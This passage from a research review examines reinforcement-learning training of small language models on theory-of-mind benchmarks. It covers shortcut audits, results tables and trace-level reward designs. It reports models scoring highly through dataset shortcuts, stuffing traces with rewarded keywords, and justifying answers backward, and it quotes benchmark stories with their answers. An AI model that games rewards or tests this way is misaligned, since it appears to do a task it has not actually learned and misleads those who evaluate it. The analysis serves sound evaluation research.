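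### How far the conclusion reaches

The title of the 2025 paper states that small language models do not learn a generalizable theory of mind through reinforcement learning. Its experiments used one model, one algorithm and three datasets, with 900 questions per dataset, so they show only that this particular training did not produce a transferable skill.

Sarangi and Salam have since moved some way towards the narrower claim. The revised version of their study, now titled *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), reports some gains on held-out tests, but these came and went unpredictably during training and did not extend to other held-out tests. A developer could exploit such a gain only by checking the held-out test during training, which would mean the test was no longer held out.

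Other experiments found similar gaps. Zhong and colleagues' 7B model fell from 43.6 to about 35 percent on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM, close to Sarangi and Salam's drop from 44.4 to 37.1. *Reality vs Counterfactual* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used questions about video to compare its own training method with the untrained model and with ordinary GRPO. The difference between its reported improvements over these two baselines shows that ordinary GRPO gained at least 24 points on its training domain and less than one point outside it.

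The training recipe affects scores even on the benchmark a model was trained on. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B model with GRPO on 720 Hi-ToM questions, in two passes. It reached 46.1 percent, against 82.9 for Sarangi and Salam's model. The tests differ somewhat, since the untrained model scored 27.8 percent on one and 40.6 on the other without a prompt to reason, but Sarangi and Salam's gain was still more than twice as large. A 14B model trained with Oh and colleagues' version of the recipe reached only 55.7 percent. They tested their models on the same benchmarks they trained on, so the 14B result doesn't show whether the skill transfers to new tests.

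Model size could still matter. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that trained on belief questions, studied this in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on some levels of question about causal graphs and tested them on others. Reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning only for certain combinations of model size and training level, and its benefit depended on how well the model could reason beforehand. A 7B model that answers 29 percent of third-order questions may start too low to benefit. No published follow-up seems to have tested this by repeating the seven-way comparison on a larger model.

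*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* used psychological experiments to compare models trained with reinforcement learning on general reasoning to their base models. It hypothesised that the trained models do better because they are more robust, rather than because they reason in new ways. If so, reinforcement learning can improve performance on social questions without any belief questions in training, by making an existing ability more reliable.

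Another weakness of the 2025 study is its small amount of data. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined training with scarce data, among other conditions, and found that models that generalise go through a long phase in which the training reward and performance on other tasks rise together. In Sarangi and Salam's study, by contrast, accuracy on the practised datasets climbed over the ten passes while accuracy on the others stayed flat or fell.

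Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ToM-Synth*, give the best reason to doubt that the failure is general. They agree that training on benchmarks leads to narrow overfitting, so they wrote new training material. They combined social factors systematically into 6,912 units and generated 27,648 questions, about 30 times as many as Sarangi and Salam took from each dataset. They report consistent gains for models of several families and sizes on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense, and larger gains with more data. Their models also improved at mathematics, science and logic, which leaves open whether they got better at social reasoning in particular or at reasoning in general.

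Even a skill that transfers between written tests may not help in conversation. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that improvements on static tests do not always lead to better performance when models interact with people (*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*).

Sarangi and Salam suggest that social reasoning transfers less well than logic because its ambiguity and nuance make the tests easier to exploit. But Hi-ToM, their clearest case of poor transfer, is the least ambiguous of their datasets, with fixed templates and explicit rules about who believes whom. The training questions are a more likely cause. Zhong and colleagues saw the drop on Hi-ToM after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and attributed it to shortcuts in the datasets.

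## Shortcuts in the training questions and training without them

Zhong and colleagues first trained models on Hi-ToM and FANToM, as earlier teams had. They became suspicious when their Hi-ToM model did better on hard questions than on easy ones and wrote traces that made no sense. Lo (2026), a co-author, adds in the lecture slides *擺脫學習偷吃步* that Lu and colleagues' fourth-order results had also made them suspicious. The team reproduced those results and looked for the cause in the questions. In their paper, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, they audit eight datasets for shortcuts and then compare training methods on the four that passed.

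### How the audit works

The first check uses a language model to look for rules. The team gave it a small sample of questions with their answers, spread evenly over question types, orders and answers, and had it propose ways to get the answer cheaply. "Choose the container mentioned last" is a typical proposal. They wrote each proposal as a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule $h$ with accuracy $A(h)$ on questions with $K$ options counted as a plausible shortcut if

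$$A(h) - \max\left(\tfrac{1}{K},\, A_{\text{majority}}\right) \ge 0.2$$

where $A_{\text{majority}}$ is the score for always giving the most common answer. The rule's lead also had to be statistically significant. They ran the whole search three times.

Because the margin is fixed at 20 points, the accuracy a rule needs depends on the number of options. It needs at least 70 percent on two-option questions but only about 27 percent on Hi-ToM, which has 15 options.

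The second check looks for word-level cues, such as an option's length or how much of its wording also appears in the story. For each feature, the team computed its mutual information with the option's correctness, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether the option is right. They divided this by the total uncertainty, so 0 means the feature doesn't help and 1 means it fully determines whether the option is right. They then averaged the scores across features and flagged any dataset that reached 0.15. Averaging can hide a strong cue. If one feature scores 1 and nine others score 0, the average is 0.1 and the dataset isn't flagged.

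Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM each failed at least one check. On these four, the rules scored over 10 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed, which means a language model found no strong rule in three attempts. The team acknowledges that some shortcuts may remain.

They conclude that questions a reader can answer by tracking objects are prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions are much safer. OpenToM doesn't fit this well, since it passed even though most of its question types are about locations, which the team classes as tracking. They also say that the four flawed sets are harmful only for training and fine for evaluation. That seems generous, because if a rule can score 95 percent, a high test score is ambiguous no matter how the model was trained.

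### The Hi-ToM rule on three stories

In their audit, Zhong and colleagues report that one rule scores 95 percent on Hi-ToM overall and 99 percent on its third- and fourth-order questions. The rule is to answer with the object's location when the first character named in the question leaves, whatever happens afterwards.

Suppose Omar, Priya, Tom, Lena and Kofi are in a study with a key in a drawer. Omar moves the key to a jar and leaves. Priya leaves. Tom moves the key to a tin and leaves, Lena moves it to a bowl and leaves, and Kofi leaves last. Nobody talks afterwards.

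- Where does Omar think Tom thinks Lena thinks the key is? Omar left first, when everyone had seen the key go into the jar, and he has learned nothing since. The answer is the jar, and the rule gives the jar.
- Where does Lena think Tom thinks Omar thinks the key is? Lena and Tom both watched Omar leave while the key was in the jar, so the answer is again the jar. The rule gives the bowl, where the key was when Lena left.

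In simple stories like this one, the right answer is the object's location at the earliest exit among the characters named. The rule agrees with this whenever the outermost character is the one who left earliest. Otherwise it is right only if the object happened to be in the same place at both exits, say with probability $c$. He and colleagues chose the characters in each question at random, so in a question of order $k$ the outermost one left first with probability $1/k$, and the rule's expected accuracy is

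$$Q(k) = \frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)c$$

With $c = 1/3$, this gives 100, 67, 56 and 50 percent for orders 1 to 4. To reach 99 percent on fourth-order questions, $c$ would have to be almost 99 percent. The rule's accuracy should also fall as the order rises, so it can't explain why trained models find higher orders easier. Another rule, which always gives the location at the first departure of the whole story, is a better candidate because its accuracy rises with order.

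A count by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Only 22 percent of their fourth-order answers matched the answer to the first-order question about the innermost character. Since they drew the names at random, the outermost character's own belief should match the fourth-order answer about as rarely.

The rule also fails on published stories. In Lu and colleagues' tomato story, Gracie is the outermost character and the tomato was in the red bucket when she left, so the rule gives the red bucket, but the correct answer is the red envelope. The rule also fails when stories include messages between characters. In He and colleagues' pear story, the question is "where does Aiden think Isabella thinks the pear is?" The rule gives the blue crate, but the correct answer is the blue drawer, where Aiden falsely said the pear was.

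A longer, three-round story in the appendix of Lu and colleagues' paper shows a further problem. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is.

| Round | Named characters present | Where the tangerine is when Oliver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oliver, Chloe, Lily, Avery | Blue pantry |
| 2 | Oliver, Lily | Blue pantry |
| 3 | Oliver, Lily, Avery | Red drawer |

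Chloe never returns after the first round. When she left, the tangerine was in the blue pantry and everyone else in the question was still in the room, so the answer is the blue pantry. The rule doesn't specify which of Oliver's exits to use. Using his last exit, the natural choice for someone's current belief, gives the wrong answer, the red drawer.

The paper may describe its rule loosely, and the program that scored 99 percent may have used the earliest exit among the named characters. That version would be nearly perfect on simple stories. It is close to the correct procedure, since a model has to work out who left first to apply it, but it ignores the order of the names and never requires putting one belief inside another. Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions would therefore still require much shallower reasoning than they appear to. Even the rule as the paper words it should easily exceed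 the 27 percent threshold, so Hi-ToM still fails, and only the 99 percent figure is in doubt.

### The rules for the other three datasets

Two rules cover the questions in ExploreToM. For questions about a room, which make up 58 percent, choosing the only room the story mentions, or the one it mentions most prominently, is right 98 percent of the time. For the other 42 percent, which are about containers, choosing the last container mentioned is right 72 percent of the time. Together the rules score $0.58 \times 98 + 0.42 \times 72 \approx 87$ percent, and a third rule, for questions about the beginning of the story, raises this to 91. The room questions are clearly defective. One of Lu and colleagues' examples is about where Abigail thinks Kayla will look for a backpack, in a story that takes place entirely inside one tent.

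In FANToM, the correct answer to whether someone knows something is "yes" 85 percent of the time if that person's name appears in the short version of the conversation. On two-option questions about facts, if one option contains the phrase "does not provide", the other is always correct.

The evidence that ToMi can be solved with shortcuts is weaker. One rule gives the last container when the question contains "really" or "now", and is right 100 percent of the time. The other gives the first container when the question is about the beginning, and is right 98 percent of the time. But *TimeToM* (2024) lists these as ToMi's reality and memory questions, the same control questions that experimenters use with children. Naming the last container is the right way to answer where an object really is. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) classes the questions about facts as needing no theory of mind, and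 they made up 519 of the 1,861 ToMi questions in its test. With that mix, the two rules would account for at most 28 of the 75 percentage points that Zhong and colleagues report for them. The other 47 points would have to come from belief questions, for which Zhong and colleagues describe no rule.

ToMi also contains stories in which the right answer depends on how a reader uses common sense to settle an ambiguity, so the task requires more than theory of mind (*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, 2023).

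### Training on a flawed dataset

To see how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, reinforcement learning with a reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning that required a direct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
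|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, with trace | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement, no trace | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All six trained models scored above 93 percent on ExploreToM and lost 6 to 10 points on Hi-ToM. Since the drop appeared under every method, the team attributes it to the data. A model that had learned to name the last container would lose points on Hi-ToM, where the last container is often the object's actual location.

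However, the experiment can't establish that shortcuts caused the drop. ExploreToM differs from the clean datasets in its stories, question types and difficulty as well as in its shortcuts, and Hi-ToM also failed the audit. A more direct test would have been to remove the one-room questions from ExploreToM and train again. The models also scored higher than the 91 percent that the published rules achieve, so they learned something besides those rules.

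The team says that the shortcuts reversed the ranking of the methods, since at 7B the trace came last on ExploreToM and first on clean data. That claim rests on a spread of less than two points near the top of the scale. They also say that shortcuts hide the benefit of a larger model, but any test on which a 3B model can score 96 percent will hide it, because a larger model has little room to score higher.

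The team had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rate traces out of 10 for logical consistency, faithfulness to the story and efficiency. For reinforcement learning with a trace on ExploreToM, logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 while faithfulness rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The team considers the faithfulness score meaningless here, because a trace that goes straight to the answer contains no reasoning in which details could be invented.

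### Results on the clean datasets

For the main comparison, the team trained on 2,800 OpenToM questions, 2,500 ToMATO questions and 80 percent of each of the two datasets with visual input. They used GRPO with eight answers per question and gave one point for the right format and one for the right answer. Replacing GRPO with two newer variants, or adding a reward for naming the right characters at each level of belief, changed the scores by less than two points.

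OpenToM's coarse location questions are about whether an object is still in its initial place, and its fine location questions are about exactly where the object is. Its multi-hop questions need a further inference, and its attitude questions are about whether a character feels positive, neutral or negative about what happened. The table shows the 7B model's results in percent.

| Question type | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement, no trace | Reinforcement, with trace |
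|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first order | 49 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Coarse location, second order | 51 | 85 | 84 | 91 |
| Fine location, first order | 48 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Fine location, second order | 33 | 68 | 71 | 85 |
| Multi-hop, first order | 55 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Multi-hop, second order | 53 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Attitude | 36 | 65 | 36 | 76 |
| Average | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |

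Reinforcement learning with a trace beat supervised fine-tuning by 6 points on average. It had no advantage on first-order questions, but it led by 10.3 points on second-order questions, with the largest gap, 17 points, on fine locations. A trace ought to help on second-order questions because the model has to work out one person's view and then another's view of it. Both methods scored far higher than two prompting schemes that involve no training. SimToM scored 49.7 percent, and AutoToM, which has the model propose beliefs and desires and score them against the character's actions, scored 56.9 percent.

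More than half of the 10.4-point gap between training with and without a trace comes from attitude questions, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. The no-trace model scored 36 percent on those questions, no better than the untrained model and close to chance with three options. Without them the gap shrinks to 5.5 points, and reinforcement learning without a trace scores about the same as supervised fine-tuning (85.8 against 86.2 percent). The low attitude score may reflect a training failure. A model that answers in one word will often give the same word in all eight samples, and eight equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. A trace makes the answers more likely to differ.

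The 3B model depended on the trace even more. It scored 83.0 percent with one, 60.1 percent without one, and 77.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues' 3B model, by contrast, kept gaining accuracy as its traces shrank. This difference supports the view that OpenToM requires more reasoning than Hi-ToM does.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining reasoning with reinforcement learning. They didn't train a supervised model on written reasoning traces, arguing that collecting good traces is expensive and would make the comparison unfair. Their results therefore show that reasoning traces help reinforcement learning, but not whether a model could learn equally good traces by imitation.

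On ToMATO, whose questions are about conversations, the differences were smaller. The model scored 67.5 percent untrained, 87.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 87.1 after reinforcement learning without a trace and 90.0 after reinforcement learning with one. Intention and desire improved most over supervised fine-tuning, by 3.6 and 3.3 points, but accuracy on emotion fell by 1.2. The average gain over those three is 1.9 points, slightly less than the 2.1 for belief and knowledge, although the team claims that reinforcement learning helps more with states such as desire and intention.

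The paper gives inconsistent figures for the datasets with visual input. Its table shows a rise from 74.3 to 83.3 percent on MMToM and from 75.2 to 81.1 percent on MuMA-ToM, an average gain of 7.45 points over supervised fine-tuning. The text twice gives the gain as 10.55 points. The abstract gives 7 percent, so the table is probably right. Both figures exceed the gain on OpenToM, but if the table is right, the claim that reinforcement learning helps especially with visual input rests on a margin of about 1.5 points.

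Lu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning does as well as reinforcement learning. Lo says in the lecture slides that this may not be true because all their datasets were prone to shortcuts. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Lu and colleagues drew their conclusion about existing benchmarks.

### Transfer to new questions

The team also tested the trained models on questions unlike those in training. The table collects these results, again in percent.

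| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM stories moved to a hospital, a museum or an airport | 46.3 | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| MMToM, apartment | MMToM, five other settings | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
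| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

(For the supervised model in the five other MMToM settings, the paper prints an average of 69.0, but its five scores average 67.0.)

The first row is the most encouraging, because a model that had practised only first-order questions gained 29 points on second-order ones, compared with 8 in Sarangi and Salam's experiment on Hi-ToM. But supervised fine-tuning alone produced 20 of those points, so most of the transfer required neither a trace nor reinforcement learning. On ToMATO, reinforcement learning's 3-point advantage over supervised fine-tuning comes mainly from the knowledge category, where it scored 87.8 percent against 76.5. In the other four categories, the two methods' scores differ by 3 points or less.

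The model trained with reinforcement learning also does well in new settings, losing less than a point on OpenToM and 2.4 points on MMToM. But the hospital, museum and airport stories are GPT-5's rewrites of OpenToM stories with the same underlying logic, so they show that the model doesn't depend on household details.

The last two rows test transfer between datasets, where earlier training had failed. The score on ToMATO rises by 2.9 points, compared with 22.5 after training on ToMATO itself. This is slight evidence of a general skill, but it is better than supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the score. The supervised model may have lost its habit of working through a problem before answering. Lu and colleagues saw a more extreme case, where their supervised models' scores on GSM8K fell close to zero.

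The gain on ExploreToM is larger, at 9 points, but Zhong and colleagues had flagged this dataset as flawed, arguing that high scores on it give a false sense of theory of mind. Following three simple rules is enough to score 91 percent on it, so the rise from 62 to 71 percent could come from better reasoning or from following such rules more often. Zhong and colleagues could have trained on ToMATO and tested on OpenToM, which both passed the audit, but they report no such run.

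These experiments also stop at second-order questions. The team found no clean dataset with third- or fourth-order questions, so they couldn't repeat the experiments on the questions that had first made them suspicious.

### Changing the story so that the answer changes

The strongest evidence for the trace-trained models comes from counterfactual rewrites. GPT-5 identified the words that determine the answer to a question and made the smallest change that would reverse the answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". A model should then change its answer if it relies on those words rather than on some other regularity.

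On OpenToM, the supervised model's accuracy fell 17.1 points, from 83.1 percent on the original stories to 66.0 percent on the rewritten ones. The accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning with a trace fell 7.9 points, from 89.1 to 81.2 percent. On ToMATO, the drops were 14.1 and 4.7 points, respectively.

The team also calculated how consistently each model changed its answer. If a model gets a fraction $a$ of the originals right and a fraction $b$ of the rewrites, it must get both versions right in at least $a + b - 1$ of the pairs. As a share of the originals it got right, that is at least

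$$\frac{a + b - 1}{a}$$

For the trace-trained model on OpenToM, this lower bound is $(0.891 + 0.812 - 1)/0.891 \approx 0.79$, and for the supervised model it is 0.59. The true shares could be as high as $b/a$, which puts the supervised model between 59 and 79 percent and the trace-trained model between 79 and 91 percent. The ranges meet only at about 79 percent, so the trace-trained model almost certainly responds more consistently to what matters in the story.

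The team checked the remaining errors by hand and found that most came from rewrites that left the right answer ambiguous, so the true drop for reinforcement learning may be even smaller.

The supervised model lost 17 points when the decisive words changed, so it must have been getting many answers from something else in the stories. OpenToM passed both checks in the audit but still contains regularities that a model can exploit, so the team's term for it, "shortcut-free", is too strong.

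Hou and colleagues used a related idea in training. Their method contrasts what actually happened with counterfactual events, and it beat ordinary GRPO by 5 points on video questions outside the training domain.

### What the traces and attention maps add

Zhong and colleagues also removed the final answers from the traces and gave the traces to the untrained 7B model. Its accuracy rose from 46.4 to 74.7 percent on OpenToM and from 67.5 to 82.0 percent on ToMATO. The traces therefore contain useful information, but a trace can reveal the answer even without its last line, as in Lu and colleagues' version with GPT-4o-mini.

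Ratings by the two judge models also rose. On OpenToM, logical consistency went from 4.2 to 8.3 and faithfulness from 2.2 to 9.4, while efficiency fell from 8.0 to 6.5. The rise in logical consistency matters most because faithfulness scores can be high without much reasoning. Models trained on ExploreToM had scored 9.8 for faithfulness with almost no reasoning in their traces.

The attention maps are weaker evidence. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within reach, and Grant moves the banana away. When the trace-trained model worked out Matthew's attitude, its last layer attended mostly to the two sentences stating those facts, while the untrained model's attention was spread across irrelevant details about Grant.

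Three PhD students marked the decisive sentences in 100 stories. In 89 percent of the stories, all the marked sentences were among the three to which the trained model attended most. The team gives no such figure for the untrained or supervised models, so it is hard to tell how much of this result is due to training. Attention in the last layer also shows only where the model draws information from at the end of its computation, and earlier layers may already have determined the answer.

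The students also sorted the trained model's mistakes. In about half, the model lost track of the character or object the question was about, for instance by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. In about 15 percent, the reasoning was correct but the model chose the wrong option.

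## Rewards for the form and content of the reasoning

When the reward depends only on the answer, a trace that follows the characters' beliefs scores no higher than one that relies on a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by choosing better questions. Other teams have rewarded the trace as well as the answer, hoping that this will make the model reason properly.

To compute these rewards, a program can check a trace's form, such as whether the required headings appear in the right order, or count words like "belief" and "intention". A judge can look for statements that contradict each other or the story. Content is the hardest to check, because the program or judge needs a reference that gives the characters' actual beliefs and goals.

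Oh and colleagues trained a 0.5B model whose reasoning on one question shows how much the easier checks can miss. In a BigToM story, a software engineer called Tanya looks over her app's code, sees no errors, and then notices that a coworker has brought donuts. The question is whether she believes the code is sound or corrupted. The model chose the right answer, but it reasoned that if Tanya notices the donuts, then she believes the code is free of errors. This reasoning has the required if-then form, uses a mental-state word and contradicts nothing in the story, so only a check on its content would catch the mistake.

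### If-then rules

Oh and colleagues started from the known problem that models often identify a character's belief correctly but fail to predict what the character will do. In their example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor still believes the pitcher holds oat milk, so she will make the latte. A model may get her belief right and still predict that she will replace the milk. The team expected that a rule connecting perception, belief and action would close this gap, for example "if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte".

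They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to write a one-sentence rule and then an answer. GRPO compared eight responses per question. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. A valid format added 0.5 points and an invalid one subtracted 0.5. The format was valid if the rule contained the word "if" followed by some text. The comparison models wrote free-form reasoning or learned by supervised fine-tuning, either from answers alone or from answers with reference rules written by GPT-5-mini. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

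| Method | Average over five models and four benchmarks | 7B model on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.5 | 27.8 |
| Untrained, prompted to write a rule | 52.4 | 43.0 |
| Supervised, answers only | 66.7 | 49.4 |
| Supervised, rules and answers | 61.4 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, free-form reasoning | 67.0 | 46.1 |
| GRPO, rules | 74.2 | 57.4 |

Models that wrote rules scored 7.2 points higher than models that reasoned in free form, and used about half as many tokens (25 versus 52). To test whether brevity explained the gain, the team told the free-form models to reason in a single sentence on Hi-ToM. This cut their reasoning to about 26 tokens, slightly shorter than the rules, but raised their average accuracy only from 35.7 to 37.4 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for the rule-writing models.

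A more important difference between the two groups is that the rule-writing models had a short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, on up to 100 examples per benchmark, to learn the format. The free-form models had none. Without this warm-up, the rules' advantage shrank to 0.84 points, so nearly all of the gain depends on it. The team did not test whether a warm-up would also help the free-form models, so the experiment doesn't show that rules are a better format.

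The results also give little support to the idea that the rules help by connecting beliefs to actions. The team chose BigToM to test that connection, and the rules raised scores there by 4 points on average, compared with 12 on Hi-ToM and 11 on ToMi. The larger models had little room to improve on BigToM, but Hi-ToM and ToMi both failed Zhong and colleagues' audit, and the one-sentence if-then rules may have helped there by stating shortcuts.

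Models could also reach high accuracy while writing unsound rules. When the team added the rules to the stories and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, rules from the 0.5B and 1.5B models lowered its accuracy. Rules from larger models raised it, except for the 3B model's rules on Hi-ToM. Yet on Hi-ToM the 1.5B model gained the most from writing rules, going from 32.2 percent with free-form reasoning to 48.9 percent. Its rules misled GPT-4o-mini, so it probably wasn't getting its own answers from them. Even the 14B model, while answering correctly, wrote a rule about a missing ear of corn that relied on a character never entering the cellar, although the story opens with him doing so.

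The reference rules had problems too. In the corn story, Jackson leaves the cellar, and then Charlotte moves the corn while Benjamin watches. Jackson doesn't know about the move, so he thinks Benjamin believes the corn is in its original place. According to GPT-5-mini's rule, Jackson thinks Benjamin believes it is where Charlotte put it. GPT-5-mini answered only 74 percent of the Hi-ToM training questions correctly with its own rules. If the faulty rules stayed in the training data, they would help explain why imitating rules did worse than learning answers alone.

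### Why the Hi-ToM scores are so low

Oh and colleagues' 7B model with free-form reasoning scored far below Lu and colleagues' 7B model, which reached about 83 percent on Hi-ToM with the same algorithm. Oh and colleagues sampled about 11,500 responses in training, roughly a ninth as many as Lu and colleagues. In their prompt, they also explained none of Hi-ToM's assumptions about what characters know, whereas Lu and colleagues explained two.

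The shortfall isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since Oh and colleagues' supervised 7B model also reached only 49 percent. The number of training questions can't fully explain it either, because Lu and colleagues' 0.5B model did well after supervised fine-tuning on just 800 examples, while Oh and colleagues' 0.5B model reached 9 percent after 720. Oh and colleagues' 0.5B model had scored 1.5 percent before training, well below chance, so it may have struggled to give its answers in the required form.

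The comparison between rules and free-form reasoning on Hi-ToM used models that had learned the benchmark poorly. Even the 14B model with rules reached only 68 percent. Longer training might shrink or remove the rules' advantage.

### Rewarding keywords and consistency

In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to recognize and explain emotions from video, sound and text. After supervised fine-tuning, they used GRPO with four rewards, for answering correctly, giving the required reasoning steps in order, keeping the trace consistent, and using mental-state words.

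The keyword reward counts how many different words from a fixed list, such as "belief", "intention" and "desire", appear in the trace. Its weight was 0.1, compared with 1.0 each for the right answer and for consistency, and 0.4 for the steps. The team kept it low to discourage the model from stuffing its traces with keywords, and the table supports that choice.

| Weight of the keyword reward | Average score |
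|---|---|
| 0 | 63.99 |
| 0.1 | 64.70 |
| 0.3 | 63.65 |
| 0.5 | 62.31 |

The keyword reward added at most 0.7 points. At a weight of 0.3, the model did worse than with no keyword reward, which the team attributes to the model favoring keywords over correct logic.

The other rewards contributed more. The model averaged 54.5 with the reward for steps alone, 61.0 after the reward for right answers was added, and 64.0 after the consistency reward was added too. For consistency, a judge model gives 1.0 if it finds no contradiction within the trace or between the trace and the input, and 0.1 otherwise. A vague trace could score well because it makes few claims that could be contradicted.

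Without the reward for steps, the average fell to 55.5. The model stopped using the required markers, so the program could no longer find its answers. Some of the benefit of rewarding form is therefore just that it keeps the answers readable by the program.

### Four stages of social reasoning

Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, used a judge and a reward model to score both the order and the content of the reasoning, to stop models from picking an option first and then justifying it. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 difficult multiple-choice questions from their own ToMBench-Hard set and kept 100 for testing.

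Their reward favors traces that go through four stages, which they take from psychological work on social information processing. The model should pick out the relevant cues in the story, interpret them as mental states, work out the character's goal and then choose a response. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(w_o R_{\text{answer}} + \tau\,(w_s R_{\text{stages}} + w_c R_{\text{content}})\big) \cdot R_{\text{length}}$$

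where $w_o$ is 2, $\tau$ scales the two trace rewards, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ start at 1 and grow during training. Because the format and length terms multiply everything else, a response that fails on either gets almost no credit for a right answer.

- For $R_{\text{stages}}$, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 1 how well the trace follows the four stages. It lowers the score if the trace mentions the answer options too early, works backward from an answer, or skips or repeats stages.
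- For $R_{\text{content}}$, a 4B reward model rates the reasoning. To train it, the team gave OpenAI's o3 model the right answers and had it write a reference for each stage. GPT-5 then scored 42,000 pieces of sampled reasoning against the references, and the reward model learned from 20,000 pairs of better and worse ones. It agreed with human experts on 87.5 percent of 200 pairs.
- $R_{\text{length}}$ penalizes repeated phrases and favors traces between about 400 and 2,500 tokens long. Its length factor is 0.5 at either limit, close to 1 in between and only about 0.02 at 200 tokens.

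Oh and colleagues' 25-token rules would receive almost no reward under this scheme, even with the right answer. The two teams disagree about how long good social reasoning should be, but both report that unrestricted traces did worse. Without the length reward, the 8B model's traces grew by about 250 percent and its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 70.8 to 62.7 percent.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on eight social benchmarks. The table averages the eight scores for each version. (The paper's own averages differ slightly for two of the 8B versions.)

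| Reward | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Answer only | 63.3 | 70.1 |
| All except length | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| All except stages | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| All except content | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| All | 68.8 | 73.1 |

For the 8B model, rewarding answers alone produced 11 of the 14 points gained. The trace rewards added the other 3 points, and removing any one of them lost nearly all of that addition. Most of the 3 points come from two of the eight benchmarks. Compared with the answer reward alone, the full reward raised the model's score from 56 to 68 of the 100 questions on ToMBench-Hard and by 8.5 points on Hi-ToM. On the other six benchmarks, the average difference was less than one point. The trace rewards mattered more for the 4B model, where they produced about half of the gain.

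Training on 700 varied questions written by people, with rewards only for the answer, raised the 8B model's average by 11 points, mostly on benchmarks it had not trained on. This is more encouraging evidence of transfer than Sarangi and Salam's result with template questions, although Qwen3 is a newer model that reasons before answering by default.

The team's evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker. They report that the fully trained model rarely mentions the answer options early in its trace, but the GPT-4o judge had penalized early mentions during training. In a human audit of 80 questions, removing the content reward lowered the accuracy of the interpretation stage from 77.5 to 71.3 percent, a difference of five questions.

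The 4B model's results on SimpleToM, one of the eight benchmarks, cast doubt on whether it reasons from mental states to conclusions. SimpleToM has questions about what a character knows, what they will do, and how to judge their behavior. With the full reward, the model's accuracy rose from 22 to 100 percent on judgments and from 50 to 92 on behavior, but fell from 90 to 86 on mental states. If the model inferred its judgments from mental states, it should not have been more accurate on judgments than on mental states.

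The question that Wu and colleagues use to showcase their method seems to contain a mistake. Isabella loves rainforests, and her mother prefers museums. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the model has to say where. The stored answer is a museum tour, although the story does not say what Ethan likes. Isabella's guest was probably meant to be her mother, since in a similar question, where a lawyer invites a painter to an event, the right answer is an art gallery, which reflects the guest's taste. DeepSeek-R1 chose the rainforest, which seems the better answer to the story as printed. The trained 8B model chose the museum, on the grounds that Isabella might be looking for a compromise.

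The model may have learned that the answer to this type of question is the other person's preference. In its trace, it still picks out cues, interprets them and reaches a conclusion, so requiring these stages did not prevent the backward justification they were designed to stop. The content reward could encourage such justification, because o3 saw the stored answer before it wrote each reference. If a question was mislabeled, its reference would justify the wrong answer.

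### Matching a reference trace

A reward can also compare the trace directly with reasoning written by people. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used such a reward in *MindPower* to train a model that watches videos of simulated homes and decides how to help. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model has to write six layers: perception, belief, desire, intention, decision and action. Annotators wrote reference versions of all six for 590 scenes.

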